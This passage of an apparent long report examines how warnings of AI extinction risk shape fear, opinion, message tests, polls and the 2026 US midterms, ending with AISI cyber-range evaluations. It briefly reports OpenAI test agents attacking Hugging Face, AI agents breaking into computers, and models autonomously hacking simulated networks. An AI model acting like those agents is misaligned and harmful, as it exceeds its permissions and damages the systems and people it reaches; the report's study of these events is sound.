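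Klein and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the theory. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers had said he or she would not run the study at such a time. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most reanalyses of the data give evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

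In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries confirmed a more modest claim, that reminding people of death makes them think about it. An extinction warning presumably does this too. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages that used the word "death" with ones that didn't, and the results did not fit terror management theory's predictions.

### What fear and hope did in an AI experiment

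In her Oxford master's dissertation, which she has not published in a journal, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of emotional tone in warnings about AI. Some time between ChatGPT's release and 2025, she randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three read an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work on reducing them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

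The frightening article raised people's estimates of the existential risk from AI the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low".

Roniger then asked about two policies. The first was a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible, but the differences between the articles were too small to distinguish from chance. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for the second policy, a six-month pause in some AI development. People were more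 likely to support a pause if they felt afraid and less likely if they felt hopeful.

This pattern partly fits Witte's model, since belief in the remedy mattered for regulation, but it also shows that reassurance can work against a drastic proposal. Someone who has just read about promising safety research may reasonably conclude that there is no need to stop AI development. PauseAI may therefore lose support by sounding hopeful, whereas a campaigner for an agency can do so safely.

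Roniger found no sign that fear made people avoid the subject. Whether they read the frightening article or the hopeful one, participants said they were more likely than the control group to look for information and to start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months. These effects were small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

This was her first study of this kind, and she acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm predictions. A commenter on her post pointed out that with only one article for each emotion, something other than the emotion might explain the results. The hopeful article also contained different facts, including evidence that people were working on the problem. Because she randomly assigned articles and not feelings, her conclusions about which emotions caused the effects are less certain than her comparison of the articles.

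### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

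Respondents to the survey estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump 20 points if a few people moved up one range. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

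Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

About 180 people attended, and they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They didn't ask about mood or what people meant to do next, so the survey doesn't show whether anybody went home determined or in despair.

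### Different ideas of the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups and found that about a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers measured five aspects of this belief, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. They then randomly assigned each person to consider one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included unregulated AI).

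| Aspect of the belief | How people who scored higher responded to the risk |
|---|---|
| The end is close | Saw it as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw it as more severe |
| A divine or supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | Gave more support to extreme action |
| It will turn out to be a good thing | Tolerated the risk more, but also gave more support to extreme action |

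Sources differ on the second row. *Apocalypse now*, a press release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, links belief in a human cause to both seeing greater risk and supporting extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links it only to seeing greater risk. She adds that the last row puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end might not be expected to resist it.

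The existential-risk narrative usually describes an end that is close, bad and caused by people. Going by the table, people who believe it should be more willing than average to support action. People who felt they had some influence over the outcome were also more supportive of action, as Witte's model predicts. But even leaving influence aside, those who thought the end was near were not generally resigned to it.

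The survey shows only which beliefs go together, not whether one causes the other. For example, people who already favour strong government might be drawn to stories of approaching disaster. According to Petrova, "extreme action" included spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law. A campaigner might count support for such measures as success, but critics of securitisation fear exactly this kind of support.

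In the same press release, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. He may be right, but the survey results that UC Irvine describes suggest, if anything, the opposite.

### Lessons from climate change

Climate researchers have more data on whether dread discourages people, though the data are not very clear. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 British adults how strongly they felt each of ten emotions. Support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggest that dread may be fear so intense that people defend themselves against it.

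The differences were small. Someone 10 points more fearful on a 100-point scale scored about 11 points higher on a 900-point scale of policy support, while someone who felt 10 points more dread scored about 14 points lower. All ten emotions and gender together accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

There are other reasons to give this study little weight. Gradidge and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, not how they felt about the climate, so the answers could reflect dread about something unrelated, such as a dental appointment. Fear and dread tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. With ten emotions in the analysis, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that luck alone would make at least one look as important as fear did. Helplessness, the emotion closest to what Witte had in mind, made no detectable difference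 to policy support.

An American study, *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, reached a different conclusion about fear. Worry about global warming predicted support for climate policies better than anything else, while fear did not predict it once the researchers controlled for other emotions. Steady worry may be more useful to campaigners than acute fear, but the two studies measured emotions so differently that it's hard to say.

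Gradidge's participants could also choose to mark certain numbers on up to eight pages of digits. The task was deliberately tedious, and each completed page paid for a tree. Neither fear nor dread predicted how many pages they finished.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of getting people to care about climate change and act on it, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1 per cent, more than any other method. The best method for increasing support for climate policy was writing a letter to someone in a future generation, which raised it by 2.6 per cent. None of the eleven increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

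If AI is similar, frightening messages will spread well online but persuade few people to do anything that takes effort. That would disappoint campaigners, but it would not amount to despair, since people who are willing to repost a warning but not to spend ten minutes marking numbers may simply be busy.

### The night America watched a nuclear war

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, gave social scientists a rare chance to study the effects of a frightening message on a national scale. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. It showed the attack and its aftermath in detail and offered no remedy beyond a closing text that expressed hope that nations would find a way to avoid such a war. Before the broadcast, some people feared that it would traumatise viewers, and others hoped or feared that it would turn viewers against nuclear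 weapons.

The Day After, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems neither to have moved many viewers to act nor to have led many to give up. A team led by William Adams at George Washington University polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions about nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after it and found modest effects. Viewers had lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades, so they may have learned little from the film. Far fewer people in 2023 had thought about extinction from AI, so that year's warnings had more potential to change opinions.

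President Reagan saw the film early, at Camp David in October, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He added that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

The film was at most a minor cause of the treaty, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw it, and a new Soviet leader made agreement possible. But Reagan's reaction fits Witte's model. He was depressed but also had the power to act, so he had no need to put the subject out of his mind. The same might be true of a minister who hears a warning about AI, which is one reason to expect more from briefing politicians than from frightening the public.

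The public was also active in those years. In June 1982, more than a year before the film, as many as a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. Many of them supported a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop building more. Campaigners could explain the freeze in one sentence and many towns voted for it, so it gave frightened people something to do, whether or not it would have worked.

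### Despair among believers

If warnings about AI cause despair, the people who take them most seriously should feel it first. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", saying that humanity was not going to survive AI and should aim to die with more dignity. Because it appeared on April Fools' Day, some readers wondered whether he was joking, and he played on the ambiguity.

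The post is less defeatist than its name. Yudkowsky imagined a reader asking whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up the fight, and he answered, "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He proposed to measure dignity by how much an action improved the odds:

bits of dignity = log₂(odds of survival after ÷ odds of survival before)

On Yudkowsky's scale, doubling humanity's odds of survival always earns one bit. Raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as raising them from 1:4 to 1:2, even though the first change adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 13 points. Yudkowsky chose a scale on which useful work never looks worthless, and in Witte's terms he was trying to protect his readers' sense of efficacy.

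This probably consoled few people. A reader who remembers only that survival is hopeless is left with an overwhelming threat and a remedy that will almost certainly fail. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied within days that people should instead focus on the ways humanity could still win. He shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm but thought the talk of dignified death would discourage people.

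Journalists have since found believers who changed their life plans. The Atlantic reported in August 2025 that Soares does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The same month, Forbes reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate.

Neither of them had given up on preventing the disaster. Soares runs MIRI and was at Harvard the following March trying to change people's minds. Blair took a job at the Center for AI Safety. Both had given up on parts of an ordinary future but not on politics, and in Blair's case doing so seems to have led to the job. Giving up on an ordinary future can still harm people. A 30-year-old who puts the chance of extinction before retirement at 30 per cent has, by that estimate, a 70 per cent chance of needing a pension. In 2023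 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is himself very worried about AI, similarly advised anxious readers to keep saving and living normally.

These anecdotes show that some people have rearranged their lives because of the narrative. They don't show how many, or whether the warnings caused distress those people would not have felt anyway. Someone prone to depression may find predictions of doom more convincing than others do. Journalists also have trouble finding people who quietly gave up, because such people don't found campaigns or answer reporters' emails.

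The people in the stories are also unrepresentative because they can act on their fear more easily than most people can. A student at a leading technical university who fears AI can join an organisation that works on the problem, but a nurse or a bus driver with the same fear can do much less about it. If Witte is right, despair or denial is therefore more likely among the people whom journalists don't interview.

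The experiments on AI warnings provide little evidence about whether fear leads people to act or to give up. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate risks, and Roniger asked participants how afraid and how hopeful they felt, but only straight after they had read an article. In a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, published in Frontiers in Psychiatry in 2024, most reported feelings such as emptiness or meaninglessness in connection with AI. But the researchers did not compare people who had heard warnings of extinction with people who had not, so they could not tell whether the warnings caused these feelings.

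In a 2021 survey on climate change of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 56 per cent agreed that humanity was doomed, and over 45 per cent said that their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. The survey can't show what caused these feelings, and many respondents blamed their governments' inaction more than warnings about climate change.

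Researchers could test whether AI warnings demoralise people by randomly assigning participants to receive a frightening message, the same message with a believable remedy, or an unrelated article. A month or two later, they would need to ask participants about their mood, savings and plans to study or have children, and check who had written to a legislator.

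## Which description of AI risk wins support in tests and elections

Some campaigners who think AI could end humanity would lead with lost jobs or harm to children, because people already worry about these. They hope the resulting laws would also reduce the risk of extinction. MIRI expects this approach to produce laws too weak to matter. Message tests, polls and the American midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence about which warnings the public responds to, but less about which laws follow.

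### The case for leading with nearer harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in detail. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They accept that AI could cause extinction and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, but they think most people react differently.

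Three years of well-publicised warnings have produced no mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The timing suggests that his death interested people in regulation more than the statement had, though people who search for a subject may not campaign about it.

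Trippenbach and colleagues offer some psychological reasons for this. They cite the doubtful claim from terror management theory that reminders of death make people defensive. They also say that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If an AI system's abilities doubled every four months, they would be 8 times greater after a year and 512 times greater after three. Most people would guess a much smaller number, which makes forecasts of superintelligence seem far-fetched to them. Finally, people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, such as a child confiding in a chatbot, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

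The last reason is the most persuasive, but people also worry about AI's effects on others. Travis M.'s *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. Of these, 55 per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35 per cent about its effects on their own lives.

People also seem about as likely to worry about loss of control as about nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say loss of control concerns them. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. The case for leading with nearer harms therefore depends on whether concern about them is more likely to make people act.

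### Eighteen messages on six themes

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions using a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as the most compelling and loses a point each time someone picks it as the least. For example, if a message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 350 times and the least compelling 150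 times, it ends up with 200 points, a score of +20 per cent.

MaxDiff prevents people from rating every message highly, but it shows only how the messages compare with each other. Suppose the woman would have rated the four messages 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. The extinction message would still lose a point, even though it persuaded her. A man who would have rated them 4, 3, 3 and 1 could produce the same score. So the message that comes last may be unpersuasive or only slightly less persuasive than the others.

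Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons did moderately well, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

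Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the theme's average. The other two averaged zero, meaning people picked them as best and worst about equally often. One poorly worded message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

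People also may not act on a message they pick as compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs might therefore lead more people to take evening classes than to attend public meetings. Messages about children look safer because they scored well whatever the wording.

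Travis M. got a different ranking by offering different options. Participants rated 16 concerns one at a time, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and none was a theme in the Seismic test. Jobs ranked fourth, and children's safety was not on the list. Every concern, including superintelligence, averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), except the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

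People who rated one concern highly also tended to rate the others highly, and a single general level of concern explained about half the variation in the answers. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. The pattern is also mildly encouraging for campaigners who hope to recruit people through concern about scams and interest them in superintelligence later.

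### From willingness to signatures

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) went further than most researchers by checking what people did. Their late-2024 experiment had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a short, fictitious political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about how AI and automation would affect the economy, while a control group read none. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements, and at the end of the survey they could follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

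Almost 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. Respondents in the Seismic test only compared messages, which is even further from action than saying they would sign.

The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But reading a political statement made people less willing overall to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had been slow to campaign on AI.

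The experiment shows that a warning about jobs can change people's opinions without getting them to act. The remedies that people favour may also have little to do with extinction. Each of the three statements slightly raised support for education and for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage. Retraining programmes would help people who lost their jobs to AI but would not keep a model under its developer's control. The experiment can't show whether warnings of extinction would have done better, because all the statements were about the economy.

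Of the people who signed a petition, 52 per cent chose the balanced one, which called for promoting AI and protecting workers from it. Another 36 per cent chose the pessimistic one.

### A warning that came with an example

The American research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI messages with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a real incident seemed to succeed where warnings from executives had failed.

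In its July script, Engagious told participants to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details then emerged about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, so for the August round Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of the risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

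The findings are only suggestive. Engagious does not say how many people took part or give their dial scores, and focus groups are too small to represent liberals or conservatives in general. The August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Either change could have made participants more receptive.

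Campaigners on both sides of the argument can find support in these results. The script that worked began with present harms, including job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face attack, and after that raised the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity. Campaigners who emphasise nearer harms recommend this order, but the script still included the existential-risk narrative.

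The July participants supported Engagious's six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, reports of serious incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction. None of the six would ban superintelligence, so the groups don't show whether people would support a ban without fearing extinction.

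### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

By September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because of the words "could potentially", even somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably say they were somewhat concerned.

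In a poll for Politico, Public First asked people how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of the 2,064 respondents thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 15 per cent thought the risk was extremely small and 7 per cent thought there was none. Another 15 per cent couldn't answer.

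Seventeen per cent of American adults is about 45 million people. If that many had really concluded that AI would kill everyone, one might expect the largest protest movement in the country's history, but ControlAI's tools for contacting lawmakers had attracted only some 30,000 users across two countries. Some respondents probably chose the most extreme answer without much thought. Others may believe their answer but see nothing useful they could do.

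Americans also seem to fear human misuse of AI more than autonomous AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the poll followed a summer in which AI agents broke into computers. A campaign about loss of control therefore addresses the lesser concern for most people.

Support for regulation is higher than belief in catastrophe. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, which may explain why Engagious had so little success with quotations from executives.

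Support for stopping AI development depends on what else the pollster offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development to reduce risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose to slow down and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The questions differed in other ways too, but it looks as if many people who support a pause would settle for something milder, which favours Amodei's position over PauseAI's.

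Polls like these mostly show what people think when asked, and an issue can worry three-quarters of the public but decide very few votes. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### How worry about AI became partisan

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a reversal from earlier years, when Republicans were more worried. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

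| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The national figure hardly changed because opposite shifts in the two parties cancelled out. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 58 to 75 per cent, while the Republican share fell slightly to 68 per cent.

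Fear of extinction has partly followed this pattern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent. Among conservatives it barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

Liberals' fear of extinction rose about as much as liberal Democrats' general concern about AI did in Pew's surveys. Their growing fear may be part of a broader turn against AI and the companies that make it, rather than a response to arguments about superintelligence. The results for conservatives are harder to explain, because their fear of extinction held steady while conservative Republicans grew less concerned about AI in general. Warnings about extinction may have kept some conservatives from becoming less worried, but the two pollsters asked different questions of slightly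 different groups.

President Trump's enthusiasm for AI can explain at most part of the split, because Republicans' concern had already started to fall by 2024, before he returned to office. Democrats' concern began to rise only after his return, once the heads of the big technology companies had become visible allies of his administration. As recently as October 2025, Clearer Thinking's study found no connection between people's politics and their overall concern about AI.

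The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of both Trump voters and 2024 Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 44 per cent of the Trump voters and 58 per cent of the Democratic voters supported a pause. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

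This matters to campaigners because a policy that only one party supports can be reversed when that party loses power, as President Biden's order on AI was. Different warnings may also suit different audiences. Trump voters in the Seismic test were drawn to messages about weapons, and conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Both concerns are closer to the national-security framing than to the existential-risk narrative.

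### The midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November tested whether concern about AI would affect votes. Democrats made large gains, and opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, was prominent in many campaigns. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, *The Intercept*, 2026) reported that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new data centres. Republicans had long controlled all three governorships, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

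Where voters could decide on data centres directly, they nearly always chose to restrict them. Most of the 41 local ballot measures proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. Opponents of data centres won all but two of the 41 votes, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), or all but one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. These votes are the clearest case of mass political action over AI in the United States so far.

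It is much less clear how far AI influenced votes for candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But voters could give that answer about any number of issues, and The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reported that nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. When an October NBC News poll, cited by Reason, asked voters to name the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent chose AI data centres.

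The exit poll's question about the most important issue didn't include AI among its six options. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, a Romanian report on NBC's results, lists the options and the answers. CNN's early figures, in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), are almost identical, but they aren't independent confirmation because one research firm, SSRS, conducted the exit polls for a group of news organisations.

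| What the pollster asked | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Were AI data centres a major factor in your vote? | Over half said yes | CBS News |
| Was the cost of living a crucial or major factor in your vote? | Nearly nine in ten said yes | The Standard |
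| What is the most important issue facing the country? (October) | 3% said AI data centres | Reason |
| Which of six issues is the most important? (exit poll) | 39% economy, 33% democracy; AI was not an option | Adevărul |

Reason argues that the 3 per cent figure understates the issue's importance, because nobody would have named data centres in 2024 and because anger about them adds to broader anger about prices. This is plausible, but the second reason would make data centres partly a cost-of-living issue. CBS News (2026) emphasised the economy and disapproval of Trump in explaining why the Democrats won.

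A more serious problem with the exit polls is that they can't show how many voters were motivated by fear of extinction. Pollsters asked about "AI data centers", so a voter who feared extinction and a voter who disliked the noise of cooling fans could both have called them a major factor.

Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo reported that 65 per cent of 1,000 Americans surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. They asked opponents to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was harm to the environment, which 28 per cent mentioned. Another 15 per cent mentioned their quality of life and 10 per cent higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, the one category of these where fear of extinction would fit. The respondent quoted from that group wanted AI "proven safe" before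 companies deployed it on a massive scale.

Another Talking Points Memo article, *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, concludes that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct kinds of opposition to AI. The reasons people gave in August support this. But the two are not completely separate. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. A person may object to a data centre because of its water use, and object more strongly because they distrust the AI it runs.

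Even the data-centre issue may have won fewer votes than the ballot measures suggest. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but the figure comes from a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in that result. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But it can't show whether data centres changed anyone's vote, because people often adopt the opinions of a candidate they already like.

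Reason, however, reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This is based on a comparison posted on X, and candidates in difficult districts may have been the most likely to raise the issue. Reason suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because so many Republicans had also turned against data centres. Campaign staff in both parties had also told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly.

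### Donors, organisers and voters

Much of the money in the campaign came from donors with strong views on AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

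Neither side's advertisements had much to do with extinction. One of Public First Action's first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on protecting children online, and another praised Senator Pete Ricketts for trying to keep advanced chips from China. A company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe helped pay for these messages about children and national security. The people who chose them evidently agreed with Trippenbach and colleagues about which messages work, at least with Republican voters.

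Alex Bores's campaign for Congress was the clearest test of whether a candidate could win on AI safety. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York state assembly, entered the race for a Manhattan seat in October 2025. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction from AI, urged readers to donate to him. Leading the Future made him its first target, and one of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

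His defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of his AI law. If Leading the Future had believed that Manhattan Democrats disliked AI regulation, it would not have needed to bring up immigration. Bores also faced a crowded field, so he might have lost without any attacks. The race may matter more to other legislators, who have now seen that opponents may spend heavily against them if they sponsor an AI safety law.

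In the Bores race, the existential-risk narrative attracted some of the donors, but the candidate also had to win voters on other issues. The ballot measures did not follow a pattern in which people who feared extinction provided the money and organisation and people who feared higher bills provided the votes. Nearly all the measures were local, and opponents of data centres could draw on established environmental groups and neighbours' complaints about problems such as noise, which they didn't need MIRI to identify.

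Some politicians are trying to combine the two causes. Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres in December 2025, nine months before he proposed to ban superintelligence. The causes overlap because training larger models requires more data centres, so making data centres harder to build could slow AI development. But a company that loses a vote in one Ohio township can build in another, or abroad, and train the same model there. Companies could also pay for their own power stations and use less water, which could win over many of the residents, including those who object to higher bills, but would not satisfy people who fear extinction.

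## Whether the resulting measures protect people against real threats

The warnings of 2023 encouraged four main kinds of measure: tests of what AI models can do, thresholds at which companies take extra precautions, outside evaluations, and limits on who may use the most capable models. Many supporters hope these measures will one day help prevent extinction, but they are also relevant to three nearer threats: cyberattacks, AI help with biological or chemical weapons, and AI agents that exceed their permissions.

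Most of what these measures had achieved by the end of 2026 was documenting risks, which does not by itself protect anyone. AISI documents a risk when it shows that a model can break into a simulated network. A company that notices a criminal using its model against a hospital has detected a threat, but it has prevented harm only if the attack then fails or does less damage than it otherwise would have.

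### AISI's simulated break-ins

AISI measures models' hacking skill on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one, The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

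AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported further successes in May, including the first on Cooling Tower, a range modelled partly on the systems that run industrial equipment. Neither range had anyone defending it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models released that year solved it.

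| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
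| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy, so the models had to find one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a team of skilled attackers would charge.

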